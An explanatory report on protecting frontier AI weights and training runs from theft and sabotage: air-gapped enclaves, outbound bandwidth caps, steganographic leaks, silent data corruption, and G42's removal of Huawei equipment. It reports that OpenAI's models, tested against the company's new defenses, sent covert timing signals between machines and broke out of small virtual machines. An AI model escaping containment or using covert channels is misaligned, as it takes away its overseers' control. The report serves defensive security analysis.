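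Shared hardware can defeat separation in software. After the September incident, OpenAI had its strongest models attack its new defenses. Constantin reports that some of the models passed signals between separate machines through timing in hardware that the machines shared. Such a signal could carry a key even if it were slow.

An air-gapped network has no connection to any outside network, so every component on it, including a hostile switch, loses contact with whoever might be directing it. Data and software still have to come in and results have to go out, so people carry them across on drives or move them through a controlled point.

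OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, an older post, objects that "airgap" is an underspecified term that hides the compromises connected services require. It favors flexible isolation that lets AI systems work offline, cut off from the internet and other untrusted networks. The complaint about the term is fair, because Thiergart and colleagues use it both for a network that may link several sites over encrypted fiber and for smaller networks inside it that exchange data with the rest. Both uses are defensible, but anyone told that a facility is air-gapped should ask what still crosses the boundary.

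### The design in the SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues combine several kinds of separation:

1. **An air-gapped network.** The SL5 network covers model development, training and internal use, and connects to nothing outside. It may include several data centers and even offices, for example in San Francisco, if each meets the same physical standards. Data from outside waits in a physically separate staging area until it has passed screening.
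2. **Weight enclaves inside it.** Machines that need direct access to the weights go into an enclave. These are the machines for training, fine-tuning, inference and research on the model's internal workings. Everything else stays outside the enclave, including less risky models.
3. **One facility per enclave.** A company may have several enclaves in different places, but no network may connect them directly.
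4. **Only signed code.** Software must pass testing and receive a digital signature before it can run in an enclave. Nobody may write and run code there interactively.
5. **A cap on outgoing data.** Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave. Larger transfers travel on encrypted drives.

A model in an enclave could design an experiment and send out a short plan within the cap. A less capable model elsewhere on the SL5 network would then turn the plan into code and run it in a confined environment. The results could come back at full speed, because the cap applies only to outgoing data.

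A hostile switch inside the enclave could still copy any plaintext it handled. To send the copy to its maker, it would have to get the data through the cap and then out of a surrounding network that has no outside connection. A hostile switch outside the enclave would handle no part of the weights, except perhaps pieces that had already leaked through the cap.

The signing rule would stop an intruder from running a program that collects the weights, but it does less against hostile hardware, because an implant in a network card already has its own processor and doesn't need permission to run. The rule would also slow researchers, who often find faults in a training run by trying small changes and watching what happens. In an enclave, each change would have to go through testing first. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues would keep rapid experimentation outside the enclaves, but that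 helps only when the experiment doesn't need the protected weights.

### How long a copy would take

The minimum time to copy a model is its size in bits divided by the rate at which bits can leave. For example, a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte.

| Outgoing rate | 8 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight | 2 bits per weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
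| 400 gigabits per second | 20 seconds | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 33 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 23 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 1.3 years | 7.6 months |

The last two columns show why compression weakens the bound. Developers often store models with fewer bits per weight so that they run on cheaper hardware, at a small loss of quality. A thief inside the enclave could do the same before sending anything out. Quality usually suffers more at 2 bits per weight, but a degraded copy of a very capable model could still be worth having. The operator should therefore base the cap on the smallest copy worth stealing, which may be much smaller than the operator's stored file.

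A cap of 100 kilobits per second looks strong on these figures, because the model would be 2.5 years old and well behind newer ones by the time the thief had a full-quality copy. A cap of 1 megabit per second looks weaker, since a model can still be near the frontier after 93 days. Delay helps less if the model is dangerous even when old, as it may be if it can help someone make a weapon. Thiergart and colleagues say operators should set the limit according to the model's size and the expected attacker, but they give no figure and list the specific thresholds as an open question.

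The main advantage of a bandwidth cap is that it slows a theft even if nobody notices it. The hackers who took the African Union's camera footage hid a large transfer in daytime traffic, which would defeat monitoring for unusual volumes. Hiding the transfer would not help a thief get around a cap, because the cap applies to all traffic on the link.

### What the bound assumes

The calculation holds only if the device that enforces the cap is trustworthy. A hostile manufacturer could build in a faster mode that a hidden signal turns on, and a test of the device's ordinary speed would not reveal it. The device is still much easier to trust than a switch because it has one simple job. An operator could choose link hardware that physically cannot run faster, or put two devices from different manufacturers in series so that the slower one always sets the rate. Thiergart and colleagues require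 two manufacturers for the encryptors between sites but not for the cap.

The enclave must also have no other way for data to leave. A management network, a forgotten maintenance port or a radio in a battery cabinet would each bypass the cap. A person could also carry out the whole terabyte on a drive that fits in a pocket. To prevent this, Thiergart and colleagues call for at least two people with the highest internal clearance to be present at all times in the areas that house the network, and for everyone to enter through a pair of interlocking doors. They also require cables that carry enclave traffic out of those areas to run in a protected distribution system, with hardened and alarmed conduit, even if the traffic is encrypted. NIST's catalog adds regular tests in which the operator tries to get data out.

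The operator deliberately creates a second way out with the encrypted drives. A thief who obtained one would also need the key, so encryption and custody, rather than the cap, protect large transfers.

If several enclaves hold the same model, their operator has to add up their caps. With ten enclaves capped at 100 kilobits per second each, a thief with a foothold in all ten could take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in 93 days instead of 2.5 years. The operation is demanding, but a manufacturer whose switches are in every enclave would already have the footholds.

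Finally, the weights must be much larger than the data that legitimately leaves. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say that an operator needs other controls where it fails. It fails completely for small secrets such as encryption keys, and RAND pointed out in 2024 that a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

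A cap limits the number of bits that leave the enclave, whatever they encode. If the enclave may send text, a thief who controls the software or the accelerators could hide pieces of the weights in that text, a technique called steganography. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word and picks among them partly at random, which leaves some room for a hidden message.

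Hiding stolen data in legitimate output, known as steganography, slows the theft. Under a cap of 100 kilobits per second, stealing the illustrative model would take 2.5 years if every bit leaving the enclave carried stolen data, but about 250 years if only one bit in every hundred could do so unnoticed. Steganography is therefore a minor problem under a slow cap, but a serious one where the operator has to let out a lot of text.

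One way to detect data hidden in a model's word choices is to repeat the calculation on a second machine. The operator gives it the same request, weights and random numbers, and checks whether it chooses the same words. A thief who steers the choices will cause mismatches. However, uncompromised machines also disagree occasionally, when tiny rounding differences change a close choice, and a patient thief could hide a little data within that normal disagreement. Checking also takes extra computing power, and the second machine must not contain the same hostile component as the first. A developer worried about its accelerators would ideally use a different make for the check, but this would increase the mismatches that occur without any theft.

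Thiergart and colleagues list monitoring for steganography as one of several additional measures and treat the cap as the limit that still applies if monitoring fails. That order seems right, because the cap's limit can be calculated, while detection depends on the thief's skill.

### What developers say they do

Anthropic has given the most specific public account of limits on outgoing data. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which Anthropic published with the release of Claude Opus 4, announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on traffic leaving the environments that hold the company's weights. These limits were among more than 100 new security controls, and Anthropic described them as more unusual and experimental than the rest. To introduce them, the company had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect intruders.

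In 2025 the bandwidth limits were not yet tight enough to stop a theft by themselves. Anthropic expected that over time they would become low enough to make it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. This approach relies more on detection than the SL5 cap does. Anthropic added that it might eventually have to confine weights to air-gapped networks, and that the limits were a step in that direction.

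Anthropic's standard did not cover state-backed groups that specifically target the company, which are the attackers who matter most here, or insiders whom a state has recruited. It required companies that host Anthropic's models to have equivalent controls, and its examples included "logical separation", which is enforced by software. That would be reasonable against criminals but would not contain a malicious network switch.

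OpenAI's recent statements describe isolation but give no bandwidth figures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, limits the rate of access to them, and runs models in sandboxes (closed-off software environments) with restricted outgoing traffic by default. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes stronger network isolation, designed so that compromising one program or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

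On October 9, 2026, Anthropic cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations. Later that month, OpenAI cut it from all training of its most advanced models, which now use a cached copy of the web. Constantin reports that full isolation is not yet possible, because tests need some outside links to run and to let staff monitor them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented sandboxed environments as the company's way of containing models during research.

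Both companies made these changes after trouble with their own models, and the stated purpose is to keep a model from escaping. The same separation would also hinder a hostile component, but only if that component doesn't help enforce it. When OpenAI's models attacked the new setup, some escaped from small virtual machines by combining several software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and found no easy way out that its monitors would have missed, but it expects future models to find more. Much of this separation still relies on software, which a compromised host or switch could undermine from a lower layer of the system.

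Google DeepMind (2025) states its aims mainly as security levels, which it recommends for models that reach certain levels of dangerous capability. Its current framework dates from April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes a new "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's SL2. This is stronger than SL2 but still far from a defense against a determined state.

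Published commitments are weak evidence of what a company does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for treating risks, a category that includes preventing theft of the weights, was 21 percent. The category also covers safeguards against misuse, so the score doesn't measure security alone, and a company may protect its weights better than its documents promise. But the paper found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

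### Serving the public through a narrow pipe

The strongest practical objection to the cap is that AI companies earn money by sending out a model's answers. Suppose a service has a billion users and each receives 1,000 words a day, at about six bytes per word. The answers total 6 terabytes a day, six times the size of the illustrative model, which averages about 560 megabits per second. A cap high enough for this traffic would also let someone copy the model in four hours. Even a thief who could hide stolen data in only one of every hundred bits sent would need 17 days. Images and video would require far more bandwidth.

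By the same calculation, a cap of 100 kilobits per second supports only 180,000 users. Serving a billion people would take more than 5,000 enclaves with that cap, and a thief with access to all of them could use their combined bandwidth to extract the weights in four hours again.

RAND recognized the difficulty in a 2024 report. It assumed that most frontier models have to be available online, noted that this limits how far a commercial operator can isolate them, and did not consider SL5 possible at the time. Several of the report's authors later argued in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of a frontier system and defend it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. RAND's 2026 design for SL5 inference facilities relies on limited connections, so it doesn't resolve the difficulty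 for public services.

Thiergart and colleagues reply that the models most in need of protection may have no public users, because their value would come increasingly from research inside the company. The company could keep its strongest model in an enclave and sell access to less risky ones from ordinary data centers. This would work if the company is willing to hold a model back, but that would be expensive if competitors released theirs. The IFP essay similarly argues that security spending in general puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals don't match it.

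A tight limit on outbound data is usually easier to work within when a model is used only internally. A limit of 100 kilobits per second lets out about 180 million words a day, or 36,000 words for each of 5,000 employees. But automated research produces far more text than people can read. If each copy of a model writes 50 words a second, about 40 copies running at once would reach the limit.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the data that leaves the enclave. The enclave can send the model's conclusion without its lengthy reasoning, combine many results into one, or send a plan for an experiment instead of all the code. Systems that exchange a lot of data with the model can move into the enclave, where their traffic doesn't count against the cap. But each system that moves in brings more software and hardware close to the weights, and all of its code must be tested and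 signed.

Isolation also costs money and slows research, even when bandwidth is sufficient. OpenAI says that its stricter research environments, which are far from air-gapped, required substantial engineering and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The IFP essay estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and argues that companies are unlikely to build them without government support.

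### Training across several sites

Some developers spread one training run over several data centers because no single site has enough power or chips. The sites must exchange gradients or weights, but the single-facility rule forbids a direct network link between their enclaves.

An enclave cannot meaningfully limit outgoing data if it has a link fast enough for ordinary distributed training, because that link could carry away the whole model in minutes or seconds. Encrypting the link would not help if a hostile component at the far end receives the plaintext.

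Sending gradients through the cap instead is not realistic. Training normally requires exchanging gradients at every step, and one full set for the illustrative model, at one byte per value, is another terabyte, which would take 93 days to send at 1 megabit per second.

Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could get around this by carrying out reinforcement learning separately and exchanging gradients once a day on encrypted drives. A 90-day run would have only 90 exchanges, so each site would have to do a lot of training between deliveries without its model diverging too far from the others. The drives would also need guards in transit and checks on arrival, since each has its own firmware and could carry something malicious into the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across several sites may be infeasible unless long-distance links prove safe enough to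 relax the rule.

The IFP essay proposes starting with small pilot facilities that run finished models and do no pretraining, the long first stage of training, which postpones the problem. These sites could also take in a model that was found to be critical only after it had been trained. Moving the model into an air-gapped building then would protect it from later theft, but would not undo any copying of the weights by a component during training.

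## What would protect a training run from sabotage?

An air gap and a cap on outgoing data protect mainly against theft. A hostile component inside a weight enclave could still halt, slow or corrupt training there. The harm it could do depends largely on how much of the surrounding computation it can recognize.

### Stopping or slowing the run

Loss of service is the most plausible harm, because a component can cause it just by failing. In conventional large-scale training, the GPUs work in step, so one failure halts them all until the operator replaces the machine and reloads the last checkpoint. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a cluster of that size at Meta has a failure every 18 minutes and takes up to 10 minutes to recover, which leaves 44 percent of the time for useful work. By the same arithmetic, a saboteur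 who doubled the failure rate would stop training, because each failure would occur before the cluster had recovered from the last.

Meta's engineers responded by dividing the cluster into groups. When a machine fails, only its group restarts while the others keep training. This raised the useful share to 80 percent, and it should stay above half even with twice as many failures.

A component could also simply slow training down. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) notes that a single slow machine can hold back thousands of GPUs. *TrainMover* (2024) cites research in which network problems slowed 40 to 50 percent of large training jobs, by an average of 15 to 35 percent. A switch rigged to delay traffic would look much like an ordinary congested one.

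A hostile firmware update could look like an accident Meta has already had. On a cluster of about 32,000 GPUs, a firmware bug put storage drives into read-only mode, and automatic tools found and removed the affected servers. Removing servers works as long as there are enough healthy ones to replace them.

### Damaging the model unnoticed

A saboteur may prefer to let the run finish but spoil the result. Chips sometimes cause the same harm accidentally through silent data corruption (wrong results that trigger no error message). The table gives published figures from Meta and Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The count of six for Llama 3 is from *LLM-PRISM* (2026), and the rate for Gemini is calculated from Google's figures.

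| Training run | Unexpected interruptions | Silent corruption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, 16,000 GPUs, 54 days | 419, about 78 percent of them from confirmed or suspected hardware faults | 6 of the interruptions |
| Later Meta run, about 32,000 GPUs | 678 | 37 of the interruptions, including other numerical errors |
| Gemini 2.5, several groups of 8,960 chips | Several an hour from hardware | About one training step in 6,700 |

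These faults are hard to trace because GPUs combine their gradients at every step, so one wrong gradient affects the whole model and the combined result does not show where the error came from. Meta's 37 cases came from only seven servers, but the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion had jumped to enormous values. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports that engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty GPUs behind one error.

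Deliberate damage could go unnoticed among such faults for some time. ByteDance's engineers also interrupted training jobs 9,582 times in three months to change code or data, and an error that appears afterward may come from the change or from the hardware. An operator who finds a server that occasionally miscalculates will probably remove it without asking whether anyone intended the fault. Recording the supplier of every faulty part would help operators spot repeated errors in one company's products, which deserve a closer look, though a bad production batch would produce the same pattern.

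A component that changes numbers without regard to their role in the model is unlikely to do the damage a saboteur wants. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that corruption can pass as harmless noise, cause a brief and visible disturbance, or leave the model permanently different. The effect also depends on where the error occurs. In small language models, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found lasting deviations when errors hit the calculations that determine which earlier words the model draws on. A switch or an optical transceiver would rarely have information about which part of the model a number belonged to.

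*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that the damage from changing one bit of a model's weights depends heavily on which bit changes. The attack software shared an NVIDIA A6000 workstation GPU with an image-recognition model and changed single bits in the GPU's memory through Rowhammer, in which rapid access to some memory cells disturbs their neighbors. In the worst of 50 attempts, one changed bit cut a model's accuracy from 80 percent to less than 0.1 percent. Changing either of two other bits hardly affected any of the five models tested, because it altered only the last digits of a weight, whereas the damaging change multiplied a weight many times over.

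GPUHammer targeted finished models rather than training runs, and error correction was off. It also failed on the A100, a data center GPU with a different type of memory. Still, it shows that a saboteur who can choose which bits to flip needs to flip very few. A drop in accuracy to 0.1 percent is obvious, so a saboteur who wanted to make a model only slightly worse would need a more careful method.

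### Fast16 and planted behavior

SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes a more careful method, used by malware from 2005 that made engineering software produce false results. According to Symantec's *Fast16*, the malware targeted two programs that can simulate explosions, and it reduced the calculated pressure only when the simulated material reached a density that uranium reaches only inside an imploding nuclear weapon. The malware was tailored to as many as ten versions of the software, which suggests that its operators tracked their targets' software updates for years.

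The security writer Bruce Schneier calls the Fast16 malware almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American, and reports that it was deployed against Iran (*Fast16 Malware*, Schneier on Security, 2026). The name appears in a leaked NSA list, with a note telling the agency's operators to carry on if they came across it. The list shows that the NSA knew of the malware, but not that the NSA wrote it. It is also unclear how well the malware worked. Symantec noticed that it seems to have added support for an older version of the software it targeted after supporting a newer one, perhaps because users saw odd results and went back to the older version.

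Fast16 is the best precedent for silent sabotage of an expensive calculation, but it ran on the computers doing the calculation, where it could recognize the programs. Few network components could recognize a training program this way. An accelerator could, and so could a server taken over through its baseboard management controller (BMC). Even then, the implant would have to keep up with training code that AI developers change constantly, and it could not easily get updates in an isolated network.

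Planting a specific behavior would take even more knowledge, because the saboteur would need to know which changes to the weights produce it. Those changes would also have to survive the rest of the training. GPUHammer cites earlier research that planted backdoors in models by flipping bits, so the attack is possible in principle, but nobody has publicly shown a network or server component doing this to a frontier model during training. Slipping harmful text into the training data is probably easier and requires no hostile hardware. Thiergart and colleagues consider even the best available defenses against such data poisoning insufficient to stop sophisticated attackers.

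### Protecting numbers in memory and in transit

Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with each small block of data. These bits usually let the hardware repair one changed bit and detect two. On the A6000, error correction uses about 6.5 percent of the memory and slows AI programs by 3 to 10 percent. It would have stopped the GPUHammer attack, and NVIDIA recommended it for that purpose.

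Error correction is no longer enough on that GPU. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stronger version of the attack, which caused about one uncorrectable error an hour even with error correction on. Each error disabled the GPU until someone reset it. In rare cases, three bits changed at once and the hardware did not detect it. The attack did not work on the newer GPUs tested or on those with high-bandwidth memory, which frontier training clusters use, so it is more a warning than a present danger to those clusters. Stronger error-correcting codes would catch more errors but need more memory and bandwidth. No code of this kind helps if the processor computes a wrong number and then stores it correctly.

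Authentication tags on network messages would expose any changes made by a hostile switch, but the operator would have to give up switches that add gradients together. It is hard to estimate how much the tags would slow training, because NVIDIA's figures for confidential computing cover inference, and training moves far more data between machines. The tags also protect data only in transit, so a faulty or hostile GPU can still compute a wrong gradient and send it with a valid tag.

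Software can check the GPU's arithmetic with a checksum that tests a large multiplication without repeating all of it. But training mostly uses numbers that the hardware rounds, so even a correct result can differ slightly from its checksum. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) explains that the operator must therefore decide how large a difference to accept, trading false alarms against missed errors. Its method avoids this problem by working with whole numbers, which suits compressed, finished models better than training.

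### Repeating part of the work

The most direct check is to repeat a calculation and compare the results. When a training step looks suspicious, Google repeats it immediately and compares checksums from each chip to find the faulty one. During the Gemini 2.5 run, Google repeated about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption. Finding a faulty machine used to take Google many hours and now takes a few minutes.

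Smaller experiments also suggest that protection need not slow training much. Altenbernd and colleagues limited the damage by recomputing the latest step whenever an update looked harmful, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues combined selective recomputation with monitoring, which added 1.65 to 6.76 percent to the running time in models of about a billion parameters or fewer. Neither team tested its method on a frontier model or against an attacker who knew about the checks.

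All these methods are designed to catch accidental faults. They are mostly used after something looks wrong, and they rely on a faulty chip giving a different answer from a healthy one. Meta's engineers, for example, switch off some speed optimizations so that healthy servers produce identical results, then run the same training on many servers and look for any whose results differ. An implant in every GPU of one make could produce the same wrong answer on all of them. Fast16's operators seem to have anticipated this kind of comparison. SentinelOne points out that a check on a separate system would have exposed the false results, but the malware spread to neighboring machines, which would then have produced the same false results.

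An operator worried about sabotage should repeat randomly chosen steps of the training run on another supplier's equipment, and choose them only after the original calculation is finished. If an implant corrupts 100 steps in a run of 100,000, repeating 1,000 random steps gives a 63 percent chance of catching at least one corrupted step. Repeating 3,000 raises that chance to 95 percent and requires about 3 percent more computing. If the implant corrupted only one step, repeating 3,000 would have only a 3 percent chance of catching it.

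The real cost would be higher. Repeating whole steps at a reasonable speed would take a second large cluster, so the operator would more likely repeat the work of a few GPUs at a time and accept lower odds of catching sabotage. Engineers would also have to keep the training code working on two makes of accelerator. Rounding differences between the two makes would still let a patient saboteur hide some small changes, just as they limit checks for stolen data hidden in a model's answers.

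### Clean copies and spare parts

If the operator finds corruption, it needs an earlier checkpoint it can trust. A digital signature on each checkpoint lets the operator detect any later change, including one made by a hostile storage system, as long as that system does not hold the signing key. Signing takes little computing compared with a training step. A signature does not show that the weights were sound when they were signed, because a machine can also sign a checkpoint that was corrupted during training.

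Old checkpoints matter for the same reason. If the operator discovers in the eighth week that a server has been corrupting the model since the third, every checkpoint from those five weeks is suspect. ByteDance saves a checkpoint at every step with less than 0.9 percent overhead, but keeping them all for months takes a lot of storage, so most operators would probably keep only a selection. *LLM360 K2* (2025) saved 360 checkpoints of an open model with 65 billion parameters.

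The same team kept four spare servers for the 60 in use, a fairly typical precaution against accidents. This would do little against a manufacturer that disabled all its products on the same day, because the spares would fail too. Spares from a different vendor are practical for optical transceivers, which follow common standards, but much less practical for accelerators, because another make needs different software. To keep training through a simultaneous failure, the operator would need far more than one spare for every 15 machines.

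A cheaper option would be to divide the cluster into groups, as Meta did, and equip some with one vendor's network parts and the rest with another's. If one vendor's parts all failed, the other groups could continue at a reduced speed, as long as the links between groups did not depend on the failed parts.

### Sabotage as state policy

Some strategists expect states to sabotage one another's AI projects as a matter of policy. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a state that tries to build a dangerously powerful AI system can expect rivals to disrupt the project, and so may hold back. They compare this to nuclear deterrence and say they are describing a likely situation, not advocating attacks. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher think this situation may come about by default if sabotage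 is easy enough, but are unsure whether it would be stable. They cite American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that deterrence through mutual sabotage could become dangerous if defenses improve. Once AI projects are hard to sabotage covertly or by cyberattack, a state that wants to stop one can only threaten to bomb it. This is a serious problem for governments that hope to rely on such deterrence, but it gives a developer little reason to leave a run unprotected, because many of the checks that protect against sabotage also catch the accidental faults that already waste days of work.

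## How have operators dealt with Chinese equipment in or near their AI data centers?

The best-documented removal of Chinese equipment from AI data centers took place at G42, an AI and cloud company in Abu Dhabi. It had bought servers from Huawei, then gave them up to get American chips and investment. The public record is fairly detailed, but much of it comes from G42 itself or from people who wanted the deal to succeed.

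### How G42 gave up Huawei

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of its president, chairs G42. Fortune (2023) reported that Huawei had supplied the company with servers and other data center equipment. G42 also held shares in Chinese technology firms, including ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

In 2023 the CIA sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to find out whether the United States could trust G42 with its technology. The Jerusalem Post, summarizing a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that he examined the company's leadership, partners and security, and that Emirati officials learned through him what changes Washington expected. NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path* adds that he hinted at problems American intelligence had found, so that the Emiratis could fix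 them. If this is right, the officer assessing G42 was also helping it pass, so his favorable view is weaker evidence than an independent inspection.

G42 sold its Chinese shares in November 2023. The next month its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it would phase out purchases from Huawei because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024, and its president joined G42's board. According to *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from the US think tank FDD, the Biden administration had blocked the investment until G42 made concessions, including a promise to remove Huawei's equipment from its networks. The deal came with an agreement, drawn up in consultation with both governments, that set binding standards for cybersecurity and export controls.

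CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, by four researchers who visited the country in late 2024, gives the fullest account of G42's removal of Chinese equipment. A G42 representative told them that the company had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion. Another conceded that a sizable portion had already lost much of its value, so the loss was smaller than the figure suggests. Microsoft officials said their staff had visited G42's sites and seen Huawei equipment being removed and thrown away.

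Microsoft's staff are the best witnesses on record, but Microsoft had a large stake in G42 and needed export licenses for its own chips in the UAE. Its staff can confirm that G42 removed equipment, but an outsider would need inventories of each site from before and after the removal to confirm that none remained.

The researchers had doubts about the wider break with China. They found it odd that Beijing made no public complaint about the removal, since it had retaliated against other countries for similar steps. *Bloomberg* reported that G42's shares in Chinese companies had gone to Lunate, an investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. The transfer is a good reason to question G42's loyalties, but owning shares in a Chinese company doesn't give that company access to a server in Abu Dhabi.

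### The controls inside the data centers

Semafor first reported how G42 protected the sites that would house its American chips (Albergotti, 2024). G42 had built its new data centers entirely with hardware from Western countries and removed every part with ties to China from its older ones, even unplugged parts. It kept the computing equipment physically separate from all other systems, such as security cameras and cooling. It screened staff, customers and visitors and did not let Chinese nationals work there. It also monitored activity in real time, partly to detect customers who might be training very large models, and hired US Defense Department contractors to attack its defenses and look for gaps.

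The separation is probably the most useful of these measures against a hostile component, because it keeps a compromised camera or cooling controller away from the servers. Removing even unplugged parts makes the rule easier to check, because an inspector who finds any Huawei box knows that someone has broken the rule. It also prevents anyone from plugging an old switch back in during an outage.

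G42's claim about Western hardware is hard to take literally, because most of the largest suppliers of optical transceivers are Chinese and Western brands have many of their products made in Asia. G42 may have meant the brand on the equipment, in which case the claim would not cover the parts inside.

Albergotti's account relies on unnamed people and does not report what the contractors who tested the defenses found. G42 declined to comment at the time. The CSIS researchers came closer to an outside check. They toured a 21-megawatt data center that G42 had built for Microsoft and received company documents listing more than 100 controls from NIST's general catalog. They found G42's description plausible and in line with normal commercial practice, but said they could not fully verify it. The UAE government paid travel costs for some members of their delegation but did not fund the research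 or writing.

Normal commercial practice is also a modest standard. The researchers noted that such controls are designed mainly to prevent crime and protect privacy, and questioned whether they would stop a state attacker in either the UAE or the United States. Even so, a G42 executive complained to them that compliance had made the company's costs too high and that it was losing customers to less strict competitors.

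### Chip permissions and American monitoring

Shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have capped the number of advanced chips that most countries, including the UAE, could buy each year. Companies that qualified as trusted data center operators could have bought more. *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy* (Adamson, 2025) suggested that the Trump administration could instead publish specific security requirements for countries that wanted better access. The administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before the caps were due to take effect. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Just Security, 2026) reports that older rules still required government approval for every chip sale to the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

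That same month the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, led by G42. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025) describes the campus's first phase as a 1-gigawatt cluster with OpenAI as the main tenant and co-operator.

G42 took longer to get its own chips. In October 2025 the United States approved chip exports to American companies in the UAE but not to G42, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). The *Financial Times* reported that month that US intelligence had collected information in 2022 suggesting that G42 gave Huawei technology later used to improve Chinese air-to-air missiles. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory", and nobody has publicly confirmed it. The alleged transfer predates the removal of Huawei's equipment, so it is more relevant to G42's trustworthiness than to the state of its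 data centers.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department cleared G42 to buy up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips, provided it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". In January 2026 the Middle East Institute urged the department to publish those requirements. G42 said the chips would run in its "Regulated Technology Environment". MENA Startup Digest's *G42 Announces Assurance Framework To Secure Advanced US AI Chips* describes this as a mix of access controls, staff screening, logging and segregation, which are largely the same controls reported in 2024.

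In February 2026, G42 agreed to build a monitoring system called the Common Operating Picture. G42 says its framework will verify where the chips are, who physically controls them and whether their use is authorized. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a pilot that uses cryptography to track every workload and lets American partners view it in real time. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told Congress that the system was voluntary and could give policymakers "total transparency". The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* says G42 was building it to Washington's specification. Both descriptions may be accurate, since G42 badly wanted the chips. Helberg's endorsement shows that the US government likes the plan, but not that it has tested the finished system.

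On July 10, 2026, the Commerce Department moved the UAE into the same export category as many long-standing American allies. The UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies can now receive advanced chips there without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse of American technology. The list of approved recipients in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets no security conditions for their data centers.

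Just Security argues that the change removed the conditions on earlier shipments, including limits on remote access from China, because the government had imposed them through licenses that no longer apply. The approved companies are still subject to rules against prohibited uses and users, and the department keeps an export control officer in the country. The July notice does not mention the 2024 agreement with Microsoft, so G42's commitments under it presumably still stand.

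G42 and Core42 have this status, which exempts them from licensing, only until April 6, 2027. Unless they have become American companies by then, they will have to apply to keep it. In September 2026 *Bloomberg* reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, with a new US-based entity as another option. The Next Web reported that they had made no final decision and that G42 would not comment. An American owner would give the US government more legal power over G42, but the sale itself would not replace the switches and network cards in the racks.

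### Stolen weights and diverted chips

In their negotiations with G42, American officials focused mostly on diversion, in which chips or their computing power reach someone the United States wants to exclude. A smuggler can ship the chips to China, or a Chinese customer can rent them remotely. Theft of weights is a separate problem, because a thief can copy a model from a data center without moving any chips and run the copy on hardware elsewhere.

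David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said in May 2025 that a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach would easily address diversion. He said that AI hardware, because of its size, is "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase" (The National, 2025). That is a fair point about server racks, but model weights fit on a small drive.

| Measure | Who has checked it | Effect on theft of weights | Effect on diversion of chips |
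| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removal of Huawei equipment | Microsoft staff saw some of it | Removes possible footholds | Little |
| Cameras and cooling kept apart from servers | Nobody by name | Blocks a path to the servers | None |
| Staff screening | Nobody by name | Helps against recruited insiders | Helps against smuggling by staff |
| NIST security controls | CSIS researchers found them plausible at one site | Helps against ordinary intruders | Some, through records and access limits |
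| Customer checks | CSIS researchers saw G42's written procedures | Keeps some hostile customers off shared machines | Main defense against remote use |
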